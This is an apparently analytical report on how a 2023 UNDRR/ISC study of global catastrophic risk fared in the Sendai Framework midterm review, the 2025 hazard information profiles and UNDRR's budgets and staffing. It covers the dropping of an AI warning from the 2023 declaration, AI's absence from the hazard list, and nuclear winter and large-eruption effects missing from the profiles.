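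1. The risks of new technologies used to be small compared with their benefits, but this is no longer so.
2. Technology, above all AI and biotechnology, now changes so fast that the people who govern risk struggle to keep up.
3. The worst case at a global scale, which the authors call an existential risk, is therefore becoming more likely.
4. The Sendai Framework already covers both existential risk and technological hazards, so the disaster field has a responsibility to deal with them.

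The Framework's broad scope gives the fourth step good support, but the step works better for some dangers than for others. The paper points out that new technologies have unintended effects, cause accidents and are sometimes misused. A germ that escapes from a laboratory easily fits the official definition of a hazard. If an army released the same germ in a war, it would be much less clear whether it counted, because armed conflict is excluded.

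Being within the Framework's scope doesn't make a risk a priority. The scope also covers small, frequent floods, and a government could spend its whole disaster budget on those without breaking any commitment.

The third step, that the worst case is becoming more likely, is the boldest. The joint study, which Stauffer also led, did not make this claim. "Existential" also has a looser meaning here than in the joint study, since the worst possible global outcome might still fall short of extinction or irreversible collapse.

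The study proposed 30 strategies for governing AI and biotechnology. It was later cited at least once outside the disaster field, in a footnote in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications.

### What UNDRR told governments

The study most clearly influenced UNDRR's *The Report of the Midterm Review*, the long account of the findings. According to the Simon Institute, UNDRR cited the study there several times. UNDRR also wrote about existential risk, the dangers of advanced AI, and "dual-use" synthetic biology, meaning techniques that can be used for peaceful or harmful purposes.

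The institute expected the report to give diplomats "internationally legitimate substance" on technological risk. This has some merit, because officials can raise an awkward subject at the UN more easily if they can quote a UN document. But UNDRR wrote the report, no meeting of states approved its wording, and the institute itself was one of its sources on technological risk.

The summary probably mattered more to the negotiators than the main report. When the first draft of the declaration circulated on 6 March, a footnote listed the main report as "to be published". Governments therefore began negotiating with only the summary available, although the draft would have had them welcome both documents.

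In the summary, UNDRR wrote that the "complexity of global catastrophic risk is overwhelming conventional governance systems". It explained that governments had designed these systems for gradual change, not for sudden shifts or the irreversible harm of crossing planetary boundaries. Cernev had paired the same two ideas in his background paper the year before, though UNDRR gives no source for the sentence.

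This is the last sentence before the recommendations begin. UNDRR did not define global catastrophic risk, give an example of one or propose anything specific to it. The matching passage of the main report has a clause on AI and synthetic biology, which the summary leaves out. In its recommendations on understanding risk, UNDRR presents AI as a help with data and advises governments to make "better use" of emerging technologies.

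The summary kept a general phrase about catastrophe but left out the examples that would have made its meaning clear to a minister. Length alone could explain the omission, because a 20-page summary has to leave out most of a long report.

A few of the recommendations would be useful in a catastrophe anyway. UNDRR asked governments to plan with scenarios, to use strategic foresight (the systematic study of several possible futures), and to agree in advance which institutions would do what. An official worried about nuclear winter could cite any of these to justify an exercise, but so could the much larger number of officials worried about floods.

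### The ISC's own report

Scientists could also contribute to the review separately. The ISC convened experts on behalf of the UN's "major group" for science and technology and planned to launch their report on 1 March 2023, according to IRDR's *Press point for journalists, policy-makers and stakeholders for the Mid-term Sendai Review* (2023).

In *Report for the Mid-Term Review of the Sendai Framework*, Pulwarty, Norbert-Munns and colleagues (2023) thought it highly unlikely that the world would meet the Sendai goals by 2030. Their executive summary sets out what to do in 11 points, on subjects including nature, displacement, mental health, local government, money for prevention, early warning and data. The summary does not contain the terms "existential", "catastrophic", "artificial intelligence" or "emerging technologies".

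This is rather surprising, because the ISC was working on the joint study at the time. Anne-Sophie Stevance, the ISC official who supported the work on catastrophes, also helped coordinate the report to the review.

The most likely explanation is that the ISC works through separate groups of experts, and this group wrote about what its members knew. But the review was the obvious occasion for the ISC to press governments about global catastrophe, and the ISC did not do so in its executive summary. In early 2023, the subject seems to have been one of several ISC projects rather than a position of the whole organisation.

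Pulwarty and colleagues come closest to the subject when they warn that there is little data on the indirect or cascading effects of disasters, which they say makes it hard to anticipate "abrupt and non-linear changes". This lack of data is an obstacle to studying catastrophes, but they raise it as a general weakness in monitoring.

They also complain that scientific institutions still have only a limited role in risk policy, and that some governments refused to act on scientific advice about COVID-19 or delayed doing so. Governments that ignored scientists during a pandemic are unlikely to listen more closely to them about a catastrophe that has never happened.

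### What countries reported

Stauffer told the New York meeting that his institute had analysed the text of all the national reports to the review, and that "almost none of them mention technological risk". He gave no count and did not say which terms the institute had searched for. Such a search could easily miss governments that wrote about chemical spills or computer hacking without calling them technological risks. UNDRR's summary, for example, cites the United States on new laws for emerging risks such as cybersecurity.

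Still, the finding is plausible. UNDRR similarly concluded in its summary that countries had improved their knowledge of natural hazards more than their knowledge of human-made ones.

The Simon Institute used the finding to argue that the subject was neglected. The finding also casts doubt on UNDRR's later statement that it took up global catastrophic risk in response to growing international demand. Governments that wanted help with dangerous new technology could have said so in these reports, but by the institute's own account hardly any did.

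Governments had many other problems. According to UNDRR's summary, many countries spend less than 1 per cent of their national budget on reducing disaster risk. Only about 50 cents of every 100 dollars of development aid goes to acting before disasters strike, and one person in three lacks adequate early warning. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *High-Level Meeting on the Midterm Review of the Sendai Framework* (2023) quotes a delegate from a developing country as saying that "our money is just going up in smoke" on recovery. Yemen's delegate complained that people often disregard smaller disasters, which is nearly the opposite of what UNDRR's advisers were complaining about.

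The reporting system also worked badly in the largest disaster it had ever covered. Only 37 countries reported their COVID-19 deaths through the Sendai Framework's online monitor. They reported about 837,000 deaths for 2020 and 2021, fewer than one in six of the 5.4 million in the World Health Organization figures that UNDRR cites. The monitor would probably record very little in a catastrophe a hundred times worse, with many governments barely functioning.

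### How the declaration lost its warning about AI

The wording of the first draft, the United Nations' *Political declaration of the Midterm Review of the Sendai Framework* (2023), is unusually easy to trace because the drafters noted the source of nearly every sentence. Many sentences came from the General Assembly's latest resolution on disaster risk reduction, and others from numbered paragraphs of UNDRR's summary. Diplomats often reuse wording because governments more readily accept what they have accepted before.

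The drafters based their statement that conventional ways of managing risk are "no longer fit for purpose" partly on paragraph 57 of the summary. The summary mentions global catastrophic risk three paragraphs later, but the drafters left the term out. It was therefore not in the text that governments started from, so no government needed to remove it.

The drafters labelled the warning about AI "new language", meaning that they had not taken it from an earlier resolution or from the summary. They wrote that all countries should pay more attention to new and future risks, including "the adverse impacts of rapid technological change and artificial intelligence". The thematic study and the main report are the most likely sources, as both treated AI as a danger, but the draft does not name either. In the next paragraph, the drafters recommended AI as a tool for assessing risk.

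Australia and Indonesia led the negotiations over the following weeks. The UN General Assembly's *Political Declaration of the High-Level Midterm Review* (2023) still calls for a better understanding of new, emerging and future disaster risks, but the corresponding paragraph no longer mentions AI. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's long summary of the 11-page declaration doesn't mention existential or global catastrophic risk.

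The Bulletin does not explain why the warning was dropped. Some governments may have objected to describing AI as harmful, and others may have thought the subject belonged in a different part of the UN. The negotiators may also have just been shortening a list.

The Assembly adopted the declaration without a vote. Under this procedure, one determined delegation can often get a phrase removed, because the others would rather lose a few words than the agreement. The deletion suggests that no influential government cared enough to insist on keeping the warning, but it does not show that most governments opposed it.

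Governments did accept that hazards can trigger one another across sectors and regions. They called for better monitoring of systemic risk and cascading effects, stronger preparation for health emergencies, and more cooperation on risks that cross borders. UNDRR and the Secretary-General had been making most of these points since 2019, before the specialists in existential risk became involved. The wording could support work on global catastrophes, but it is broad enough to support almost any work on disasters.

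### The panel on foresight, and India's question

The meeting's main discussion of AI came too late to affect the declaration, which delegates adopted on Thursday 18 May. The panels that discussed AI met the next day.

One of the four panels dealt with strategic foresight. Duncan Cass-Beggs, a foresight specialist from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, told delegates that no part of government or the UN was obviously responsible for AI risk. He said the departments that dealt with AI were usually trying to promote it. He acknowledged that the issue might seem too big for the Sendai Framework, but wanted disaster specialists to speak up about it. He also thought a coalition of countries might have to press the leading AI powers to act responsibly.

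Stauffer made five proposals at the same panel:

- Pay more attention to technological risks, which often originate in a few rich countries but can affect everyone.
- Coordinate better, using the Sendai Framework as it stands.
- Put more effort into prevention, because some disasters would be too severe to respond to.
- Involve private companies, which create most of the risk, perhaps by learning from bodies such as the International Labour Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency.
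- Include poorer countries, so that reducing the risks of AI goes together with widening access to technology.

He argued that all this needed only political will to begin, not new knowledge or processes. That was probably a good tactic with officials who already had too many processes. But he also said that governments and international organisations change their budgets only after disasters, and that prevention would mean transforming institutions. If so, the political will he called for would be hard to get.

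The Bulletin records three governments speaking from the floor, of which only India took up AI. China described its work on risk data, and Mexico talked about how to communicate risk to the public.

India's representative, Pramod Kumar Mishra, said he fully agreed that there were some risks. He compared the debate about AI with earlier ones about nuclear energy and the internet, which had transformed development and also brought cyberattacks. He asked whether the aim was "to create a fear that it can destroy the whole world" or to encourage the technology, and called for a more informed approach. India also asked whether too much attention to risk might deprive countries of chances to develop.

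Stauffer answered that risk and opportunity were not a trade-off, and Cass-Beggs said that people should consider both at once. Stauffer dismissed the trade-off a little too quickly, because rules that slow down a dangerous technology may also delay its benefits, and the delay may hurt poor countries more than rich ones. But Mishra's nuclear comparison only partly supports his case. Governments did encourage nuclear power, but they also created an international agency to inspect it, and Stauffer had suggested that agency as one of his models.

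The official summary records that panelists encouraged the disaster field "to incorporate and advocate for technological risk management approaches". The Simon Institute described this as a strong message. Two of the four panelists had made the case about AI, including one from the institute itself. The organisers wrote the sentence to report the panelists' views, and governments did not negotiate it or take on any commitment through it.

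The rest of the programme had even less on the subject. Alongside the formal sessions, UNDRR ran public events on 18 topics, including urban development, displacement, education and landlocked countries. None of the topics was global catastrophe or the dangers of new technology.

Perhaps the best example of preparing for extreme shocks came from the finance panel, where Avinash Persaud, a Caribbean envoy, said that Barbados was the only country to put pandemic clauses in its bonds. UNDRR's summary mentions similar clauses that allow an immediate pause in debt payments after a disaster, so that a government keeps its cash when it most needs it. Such clauses would probably help much less in a global catastrophe, because the lenders would be in trouble too. But Barbados did change its practice, and it could do so without any talk of existential risk.

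### How the gender plan fared

The proposal for a gender action plan in the same negotiations shows what more serious support from governments looks like. In the first draft, states would have asked UNDRR to lead work on such a plan for the Sendai Framework. The drafters took this request from a 2022 text of the UN Commission on the Status of Women, and it named both the office responsible and the document to be produced.

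The negotiators weakened this too, and in the final declaration governments only noted that work on a plan was under way. But at the meeting Colombia called for the plan's urgent adoption, and the Bulletin reported widespread support for finishing it by the end of the year. It came out a little late, in 2024. The following June, speakers in Geneva compared their experience of carrying out this and similar plans, and complained about ministries with competing priorities.

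Work can continue despite a weak phrase in a declaration if governments have asked for it elsewhere and keep asking. On global catastrophic risk, the draft mentioned no earlier request of this kind and named no task, and no government visibly spoke up for the subject in New York.

### The 2025 Global Platform

UNDRR held a Global Platform for Disaster Risk Reduction in Geneva from 2 to 6 June 2025, the first since the midterm review. More than 3,600 people from 165 countries attended in person or online. Many speakers mentioned the review, but mainly for its finding that the world was not on track to meet all its commitments.

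The main themes in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's overview were money, local communities and lasting institutions for recovery. Aid budgets were shrinking, so delegates looked for domestic funding, such as funds that governments approve in advance and insurance that pays out automatically when, say, rainfall passes a set level. The overview does not mention existential or global catastrophic risk. One of the many side events may have dealt with it, but the Bulletin's reporters did not include it among the subjects they thought defined the week.

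AI came up during the preparatory days as a tool. Michelle Chivunga of Global Policy House, for instance, discussed using it to help local governments with their data and to track funding. UNDRR had given it the same role in the summary two years earlier.

Speakers at the session "Learning from Large-Scale Disasters" discussed flood prevention in China, disaster payments in Canada and the 2023 earthquake in Türkiye. In each case, most of the world was unharmed and could have helped. Stauffer and colleagues had asked in 2023 for a broader idea of "large-scale" that would include global catastrophes, but the session showed no sign of it. Makiko Ohashi, a Japanese official, came closest when she recommended planning on the assumption that a mega-disaster could happen at any time.

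At another session, participants tried to connect the midterm review with the Pact for the Future, the agreement on international cooperation that UN members adopted in 2024. They could have raised catastrophic risk there, since the Pact came out of *Our Common Agenda*, where Guterres had used the term. Instead, they discussed local government, access to finance and citizen science.

The meeting produced the Geneva Call for Disaster Risk Reduction. Like the Bali Agenda for Resilience from the 2022 meeting, it is a chair's summary rather than a text that governments negotiated. Even a strong statement about catastrophes in such a summary would therefore be weaker evidence of what governments accept than a mild one in the 2023 declaration.

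### The talks on what follows Sendai

The Sendai Framework expires in 2030, and governments are expected to begin talks on its successor in 2027. Those talks will give supporters of work on global catastrophic risk a much better opportunity than the midterm review did. The review was about how to carry out the existing agreement, whereas a new one could change the scope, targets and official definitions.

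The negotiators of the present Framework brought man-made hazards fully into it in 2015 but dropped armed conflict. So far, AI seems more likely to be left out, as armed conflict was, though a serious accident could change that quickly.

Cernev has already proposed that the next agreement's targets and data cover global catastrophic risk. Pulwarty and colleagues also wrote with a post-2030 framework in mind, but they mainly wanted to make risk reduction central to sustainable development. The two aims are compatible, but an agreement could make risk reduction central without mentioning a global catastrophe. If the ISC also wants the agreement to cover global catastrophic risk, it will have to argue for that more plainly than it did in the 2023 executive summary.

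The 2023 declaration drew heavily on the Assembly's resolution on disaster risk reduction from the previous December. The Assembly passes a new one every year, so these resolutions are a place to look for early signs of support. If one of them mentioned global catastrophic risk, or even described it plainly, before talks on the next agreement begin, drafters could copy the wording as language that states had already accepted. In 2023, drafters who wanted to include the concern would have had only a single sentence by UNDRR to rely on.

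## Did the official list of hazards change?

The official list of hazards changed a good deal in 2025, but very little in the ways the 2023 joint study suggested. AI and climate change still have no entries, and the entries on nuclear weapons and asteroids describe damage to a city or region, never to the whole world. The biggest addition, a section on how one hazard triggers another, does part of what the study suggested, but the idea predates the study.

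The list is a better test of the study's influence than the 2023 declaration, because UNDRR and the ISC can revise it without negotiating with diplomats. Stauffer and colleagues had offered their findings for the next update. The timing was good, because UNDRR and the ISC had set up a steering group for the update in August 2023, a month before the study appeared. They released the new list in June 2025.

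### How a hazard gets on the list

Governments agreed in the Sendai Framework to deal with hazards of every kind, but they had no common list of them. Murray and Jacot Des Combes explain in *UNDRR/ISC Hazard Information Profiles Updated for the Global Platform* that without standard definitions it is hard to report losses, build warning systems or plan a response. UNDRR and the ISC therefore set up a working group in May 2019, which published a list of 302 hazards in 2020 and a profile of each one in 2021.

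UNDRR and ISC's *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (2025), a draft of the latest technical report, sets out three conditions for including a hazard:

- It could affect a community.
- Someone can measure where and when it happens.
- People can take measures against it, both before and after it strikes.

The working group left out complex human activities that can't be reduced to a few definite hazards, as well as drivers such as climate change. According to Jacot Des Combes, in *Hazard Information Profiles*, anything that experts wanted to add in 2025 had to meet the same three conditions.

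Each original profile was one to four pages long and gave a definition, synonyms, a scientific description, any numerical thresholds, the relevant treaties, and examples of causes, effects and ways to manage the risk. The 2025 profiles also cover how scientists monitor the hazard and which other hazards it is linked to.

Eight technical teams, one for each type of hazard, revised the profiles under a steering group chaired by Virginia Murray of the UK Health Security Agency. UNDRR's *Hazard definition and classification review* (2025) reports that 330 authors and reviewers from more than 150 organisations took part and that the final list has 281 hazards. The launch notice, UNDRR and ISC's *From heatwaves to cyber threats* (2025), gave the number of hazards as 282.

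The list became shorter mainly because the teams merged duplicates. It used to have four tsunami profiles, separated by cause, and now has one. The number of geological hazards alone fell from 35 to 25. The teams also wrote umbrella profiles, such as one for toxic gases, to cover hazards too numerous to profile individually. New entries include marine heatwaves, space debris and tunnel failure.

### What became of the catastrophic hazards

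PreventionWeb's *2025 Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs) online reference* (2025) has the full list. The table compares this list with the joint study's ten hazards and two missing drivers, and adds asteroids.

| Hazard or driver | Nearest profile in 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Volcanic gases and aerosols | Volcanic Gases and Aerosols (GH0205) | Kept |
| Deadly pandemics | Pandemic Influenza (BI0244), COVID-19 (BI0205) and others | No entry for pandemics in general |
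| Antimicrobial resistance | Antimicrobial Resistance (BI0601) | Two profiles merged |
| Harmful algal blooms | Harmful Algal Blooms (BI0603) | Kept |
| Nuclear agents and nuclear winter | Nuclear Agents (TL0603) | Kept, without nuclear winter |
| Radiation agents | Radioactive Agents & Material (TL0602) | Two profiles merged |
| Infrastructure disruption | Critical Infrastructure Failure (TL0207) | Covered |
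| Internet of things | None | Absorbed into other cyber profiles |
| International armed conflict | International Armed Conflict (SO0101) | Kept |
| Environmental degradation from conflict | Environmental Degradation from Conflict (SO0202) | Kept |
| Climate change | None | Still absent |
| AI | None | Still absent |
| Asteroid impact | Near-Earth Object (ET0205), Meteorite Impact (ET0203) | Kept and expanded |

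UNDRR and ISC do not explain in their account of the technological hazards why they left out AI. The inclusion rules may be the reason, since it is hard to say where and when "AI" happens, and many of its dangers are complex human activities. But the teams did not apply these rules very strictly. The list includes Violence (SO0301), Pollution (TL0302) and Supply Chain Failure (TL0206), each of which covers many different things. An umbrella profile would have suited AI fairly well, with narrower entries added once experts agreed on them.

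The case for leaving out climate change is stronger. Its effects are already on the list as heatwaves (MH0501), sea level rise (EN0402) and now marine heatwaves (MH0708), so a separate entry could lead governments to count the same losses twice. UNDRR and the ISC suggest using the profiles to identify which hazards climate change influences, as part of international efforts to compensate countries for climate damage.

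The official list no longer has an entry for the internet of things, one of the study's ten hazards. The technological team replaced that profile and four other cyber profiles with four new ones: Advanced Persistent Threat (TL0103), Denial of Service (TL0104), Supply Chain Attack (TL0105) and Social Engineering (TL0107). These sort attacks by method, which is probably more useful to someone defending a hospital's computers. The study's case for this hazard was weak, so removing the entry does little harm. Still, the team probably did not consider it one of the ten most dangerous hazards in the world.

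The list has 45 profiles in its group of specific infectious diseases, including smallpox (BI0235), but none for engineered pandemics. The closest entries are broad, such as Airborne Diseases (BI0101) and Biological Agents (BI0602). Profiles of known diseases are a sensible way to record outbreaks, but the next pandemic may come from a germ that hasn't been identified yet.

### Nuclear weapons and asteroids

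UNDRR's *Nuclear Agents*, the entry closest to nuclear war, describes the blast, burns and fallout from a single explosion, mostly in the context of a terrorist attack. The zone of dangerous radiation may extend 20 miles (32 km). The only evidence in the section on impacts is that people who survived within 1,500 metres of the explosions at Hiroshima and Nagasaki lost an average of 2.6 years of life to cancers caused by radiation.

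The profile does not mention smoke, cooling or famine, although Stauffer and colleagues had paired this hazard with nuclear winter. The omission is more surprising because SCOPE, which produced the 1980s study of nuclear war, was among the organisations that nominated experts for the 2025 update. The description of the effects is almost the same as in the 2021 version, PreventionWeb's *Nuclear agents*. The 2025 version adds advice on shelter, evacuation and iodine tablets, and describes the 321 stations that monitor for nuclear tests.

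The asteroid profiles improved more. In 2021, UNDRR's *Meteorite Impact* listed kinds of harm, from blast waves to tsunamis, without relating them to the object's size. UNDRR has since added a scale of damage by size. Objects a few metres across do only very local damage, those over about 50 metres can leave large craters, and those over 100 metres endanger areas "of tens to hundreds of kilometres". The scale ends there, so an asteroid 10 kilometres across, which could cause a mass extinction, falls in the same class as one of 150 metres. UNDRR cites a work titled *Meteorites, Impacts, and Mass Extinction* in the profile, but only for details of the Chelyabinsk meteor.

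UNDRR's meteorite profile lists risk management as "Not Applicable". The guidance is instead in UNDRR's *Near-Earth Object*, which explains the international warning network and the group that plans deflection missions. Under its civil defence threshold, governments should begin preparing on the ground when an object over 20 metres across has a more than 10 per cent chance of hitting the Earth within 20 years. This is good advice for saving a city, but UNDRR describes no effects beyond the regional ones in the meteorite profile.

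### Why the study had so little effect

UNDRR and the ISC knew about the study. Jenty Kirsch-Wood and Anne-Sophie Stevance, the two officials who had supported the work on global catastrophe, both contributed to the 2025 technical report. But the draft's reference list does not include the joint study, and the main text does not contain the terms "existential", "catastrophic" or "escalation potential".

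The update's design probably explains much of this. Jacot Des Combes, who works on the profiles for the ISC, describes a "light touch" approach in which the teams would mostly add new science, check references and cover the links between hazards. Each team handled one type of hazard, and the extra working groups dealt with users, links between hazards and computer access, so nobody had the specific job of looking for worst cases.

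In a 2023 user survey with 154 respondents, more than 88 per cent found the content useful. Users also suggested more pictures, plainer language, more precise information for emergencies, better links to computer systems, and an explanation of how hazards interact.

Another obstacle is judging hazards by past accidents, as the chemical team did. The team gave ammonium nitrate its own profile because of the number and scale of past explosions, and dropped phosphine because accidents with it tend to be much smaller. This is a reasonable way to choose among industrial chemicals, but applied to the whole list, it would disadvantage any hazard whose worst form has never happened. The draft report does not show that other teams used the same test, but all of them relied on specialists who mostly study past events.

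None of this fully excuses the omission of nuclear winter. AI would have needed a new entry and perhaps an argument about the rules, but nuclear winter needed only a paragraph in a profile the team was already revising, and the light-touch approach allowed new scientific information. The same is true of large asteroids.

### The new section on links between hazards

Each profile now has a "multi-hazard context" section with a simple diagram. The hazard is in the middle, the hazards that can trigger it are above, and the ones it can trigger are below. Experts distinguish three main kinds of link:

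- **Triggering.** One hazard causes another. A tropical storm floods the sewers, for example, and the flood leads to cholera.
- **Amplifying.** One hazard makes another more likely or more severe, as drought does with wildfires.
- **Compound.** Two hazards strike the same place or at about the same time, such as an earthquake during a spell of extreme cold, and together do a different amount of harm than they would separately.

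The diagrams show only triggering links. The teams mention amplifying links in the text where they have information, and mostly leave compound links for a later edition. UNDRR and ISC call the result "highly simplified" and acknowledge that it leaves out exposure and vulnerability.

Mapping which hazards trigger others does some of what Stauffer and colleagues asked for, since such a map is a natural place to start looking for circuit breakers. The draft report also advises planners to allow for cascades and "complex interactions amplifying effects" instead of looking only at separate types of hazard. Both ideas could be used in a guide to global catastrophic risk with little editing.

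A diagram of triggers does not show scale, so a link between a storm and a power cut looks the same whether the power fails in one town or across a whole continent. UNDRR and the ISC also note that nobody has standardised exposure and vulnerability the way the profiles standardise hazards. They recommend setting up an expert group to do this, and its work might eventually help the study of catastrophes more than adding another hazard to the list.

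The new section probably did not come from the joint study. In 2020 the original working group had already recommended addressing "cascading and complex hazards", and users asked for the same thing in 2023. Researchers from a European project on multiple hazards then wrote the background paper, *The multi-hazard context* (2025). The study may have encouraged the work somewhat, but the section fits the older interest in systemic risk so well that it would very likely exist anyway.

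### Following a large eruption

A large volcanic eruption is a good test of the new links because Stauffer and colleagues made a serious case that one could cause a worldwide food crisis. A planner tracing the effects of a magnitude 7 eruption would find no entry on the list for the eruption as a whole, only for five of its products: lava, ash, gases, volcanic mudflows, and fast currents of hot gas and rock. The planner would begin with ash and gases because they travel furthest.

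UNDRR's *Ash/Tephra Fall (including Volcanic Ballistic Projectiles)* (GH0202) states that fine ash can drift for thousands of kilometres, disrupt air traffic, pollute water and damage crops. Falling ash and rock have killed 4,315 people since 1500, not counting those hit by larger blocks, at a median distance of 10 km from the volcano. The profile covers the effects on farms where the ash falls, but not on the food supply of places further away.

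UNDRR's *Volcanic Gases and Aerosols* (GH0205) lists five hazards that the gases can trigger, and says there may be others: acid rain (EN0105), soil pollution (TL0303), soil degradation (GH0402), air pollution (EN0102) and critical infrastructure failure (TL0207). Acid rain damages crops, so a planner who follows these links again gets to a farm, but still one that the volcano's own pollution has reached.

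A separate heading on climate covers the worldwide effect of eruptions. A large explosive eruption can put fine particles into the stratosphere, which cools the Earth's surface for months or years. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, temperatures fell by 0.2 to 0.5°C for about two years. Of the profiles for eruptions, nuclear weapons and asteroids, this is the only one that describes a global effect. Other entries, such as COVID-19 and sea level rise, also concern global hazards.

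The profile's chain of effects ends with the cooling and leaves out the failed harvests, export bans and famine that could follow. Harvests did fail in Europe and North America in 1816, the year after Mount Tambora erupted in Indonesia.

UNDRR estimates that about 800 million people are exposed to volcanic gases because they live within 100 km of a volcano that has erupted in the past 10,000 years. This figure happens to equal the threshold for a global catastrophe, but the two measure different things. If an eruption makes harvests fail, the people exposed are those who depend on the food, however far they live from the volcano.

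The chain stops early partly because the diagrams connect only hazards on the list. Famine, crop failure and food shortage are not on it, because disaster specialists usually treat them as impacts, so even a complete diagram would end before the point at which most people die. Only a careful planner who already suspected where the chain led could reconstruct some of it from Freeze (MH0504), Supply Chain Failure (TL0206), Financial Shock (SO0401) and Civil Unrest (SO0103). A few sentences on food under "Impacts" would solve most of the problem.

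### Why a place on the list matters

The list gives officials a common set of names and codes for recording disasters. UNDRR uses it in the Sendai Framework's online monitor and in a newer system for tracking losses, which it developed with WMO and the UN Development Programme. The World Health Organization and the International Organization for Migration have also built the hazard profiles into their reference systems. The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies' *Taxonomy* includes the 2025 codes alongside an older international scheme that has only 24 codes, one of which is "Other".

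Officials can still record an event that has no code, but they may enter it under several headings or leave out its cause. If a faulty AI system shut down a country's power grid, for instance, they could record the losses under blackout (TL0209). Anyone who later wanted to count disasters involving AI would then have to read the individual records. Losses from a large eruption could similarly be spread across five volcanic profiles and several others.

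The list can also influence which dangers a government considers. In the Maldives, officials and others used the profiles to match local terms to international ones. They then checked the hazards that concerned them against disaster statistics and projections of future risk, and chose some for closer study. The results informed the country's disaster strategy for 2024 to 2030. A government could add AI or nuclear winter to an exercise like this, but a participant would have to suggest it.

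New UN statistical guidance may make the codes more important. In March 2026 the UN endorsed the Global Disaster-Related Statistics Framework, its first worldwide guidance for governments on producing disaster statistics. According to Eco-Business' *UN endorses first-ever global statistical framework to measure disaster risk and impacts*, the framework covers the frequency and severity of disasters, economic losses, damage to infrastructure, exposure, vulnerability and the capacity to cope. It sets a single approach for national statistics offices and disaster offices, which in many countries have kept separate figures.

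UNDRR and the ISC wanted the hazard list to work with this framework, and their draft report recommends translations and conversion tables. The announcement of the framework does not mention the profiles, so it is unclear how many countries will use the same codes. The codes have a good chance of being adopted, because UNDRR and the UK Health Security Agency, which ran the survey of the profiles' users, were two of the three chairs of the expert group behind the framework.

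These statistics are of limited use for global catastrophes, because a hazard that has never caused one has no such losses to record, even if it has a code. Being on the list therefore matters more for risk assessments, where officials consider what might happen. The framework's figures on exposure and vulnerability could be more helpful, for example if they showed how many people in a country depend on imported grain.

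Jacot Des Combes (2025), in *The 2025 Hazard Information Profiles Update*, told a scientific meeting in Beijing that another revision would follow in "a couple of years". The draft report recommends looking more closely at some categories to find emerging hazards. The new numbering leaves gaps for additions, so the technological team could give AI the next free cyber code, TL0108, without renumbering anything else.

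## Has either body given the subject money, staff or targets?

Neither UNDRR nor the ISC appears to have given global catastrophic risk its own budget line, unit or target. UNDRR planned to spend several million dollars on systemic risk in 2024 and 2025, and some of that could have paid for work on catastrophes, but it mostly reported results on floods, storms, early warning and finance. Donors pay for nearly everything UNDRR does and earmark most of the money, so it has to fund any subject they don't ask for from the remainder, which other work also needs.

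### The work programme for 2024–25

UNDRR sets its direction in a strategic framework every four or five years and turns this into costed two-year work programmes. The four objectives of the 2022–2025 framework were better information about risk, stronger governance, more investment, and advocacy. UNDRR's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists the 13 results the office was pursuing under these objectives, in areas such as climate policy, local government, infrastructure and training. None of the 13 mentions catastrophic, existential or technological risk.

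The work programme for 2024–25 was the first to begin after the joint study came out, so it is the natural place to look for an effect on UNDRR's plans. UNDRR put the total cost at 135 million dollars and gave a price for each piece of work. The objective on risk information, which is closest to the study's subject, came to 46.6 million:

| Planned work, 2024–25 | Million dollars |
|---|---|
| Helping governments assess risk across whole systems | 9.4 |
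| Knowledge about systemic risk and cascading effects | 5.6 |
| A research agenda on disaster risk | 5.3 |
| Joining up disaster and climate policy within countries | 2.3 |
| Joining up disaster and climate policy globally | 1.9 |
| Monitoring progress under the Sendai Framework | 6.3 |
| Tracking disaster losses | 4.4 |
| The Global Platform conference | 11.4 |

A sequel to the joint study would fit best in the second row, which is about 4 per cent of the whole programme and half the cost of the conference. UNDRR planned to spend this money on two Global Assessment Reports, one on adapting to extreme events and one on investment. It also promised guidance on how risks "escalate and cascade across systems", which sounds much like the joint study, but the only topics it named were gender and disability.

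There were also to be further briefing notes on "topical risk-related issues". UNDRR had named existential risk as a topic when it planned the joint study, but it left the topics of these notes open. Staff could return to catastrophes, but no one was committed to doing so.

The same plan provides money for subjects that UNDRR has taken up. Climate change has its own result, with two pieces of work and 4.2 million dollars. The plan's 135 million dollars was 23 per cent, or about 25 million, more than the previous programme had required, and UNDRR attributed the increase mainly to its new ambitions on early warning. The General Assembly had endorsed the promise on early warning that the Secretary-General made in a 2022 speech, and within two years the subject accounted for the office's largest planned increase.

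UNDRR also built the programme around the declaration governments adopted in May 2023. For the work on risk information, it picked out three of the declaration's commitments: to account for disasters in development policy, to promote science and technology to strengthen resilience, and to use international conferences to review progress. The negotiators had dropped the warning about AI, so UNDRR's planners could not cite it as a statement by governments.

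The programme includes some numerical targets on systemic risk. By the end of 2025, UNDRR wanted four new countries to have begun analysing cascading and systemic risks with its help, and 25 per cent more countries to be using its risk information. It had already tried out a method for assessing several connected hazards in Costa Rica, Eswatini, Sudan and Somalia. UNDRR could meet both targets without any country considering a disaster that extends beyond its own region.

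### Who would do the work?

UNDRR's organisation chart for 2024–25 has no unit for catastrophic risk or dangerous technology. Work on global catastrophes would most naturally fit in the Global Risk Analysis and Reporting unit in Geneva, part of the branch responsible for risk knowledge, since UNDRR's risk analysts helped write the joint study. Other units handle Sendai data, training, campaigns, partnerships and fundraising, and there are regional offices in Nairobi, Bangkok, Panama, Brussels and Cairo.

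A chart does not show how officials spend their time, and someone in Geneva may well work on the subject for part of the week. An annex to the United Nations' *Proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025) breaks posts down by entity and source of funding, but does not show what each person works on. These sources therefore do not show whether any post is dedicated to the subject.

Governments also lend staff to the office. In 2025, according to UNDRR, Australia, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and the United States together provided eight Junior Professional Officers, who are young professionals paid for by their own governments. A single interested government could probably use this route to provide the first full-time official for global catastrophic risk, without waiting for the rest of the UN to agree.

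### What UNDRR reported on systemic risk

The work on systemic risk that UNDRR reported for 2025 stops well short of tracing failures to the scale of a global catastrophe.

The main product was the *Global Assessment Report 2025*. Official estimates put the direct cost of disasters at about 202 billion dollars a year. UNDRR explains in its *Annual Report 2025* that the assessment raised this to more than 2.3 trillion, or roughly 2 per cent of the world's GDP, by adding cascading effects, broken supply chains and damage to ecosystems. The higher estimate covers systemic risk in the full sense, and a finance minister who sees a figure eleven times as high may be more willing to pay for prevention. But it is an annual cost for a world in which trade, insurance and aid still function, so it would not help anyone estimate what happens when all three stop.

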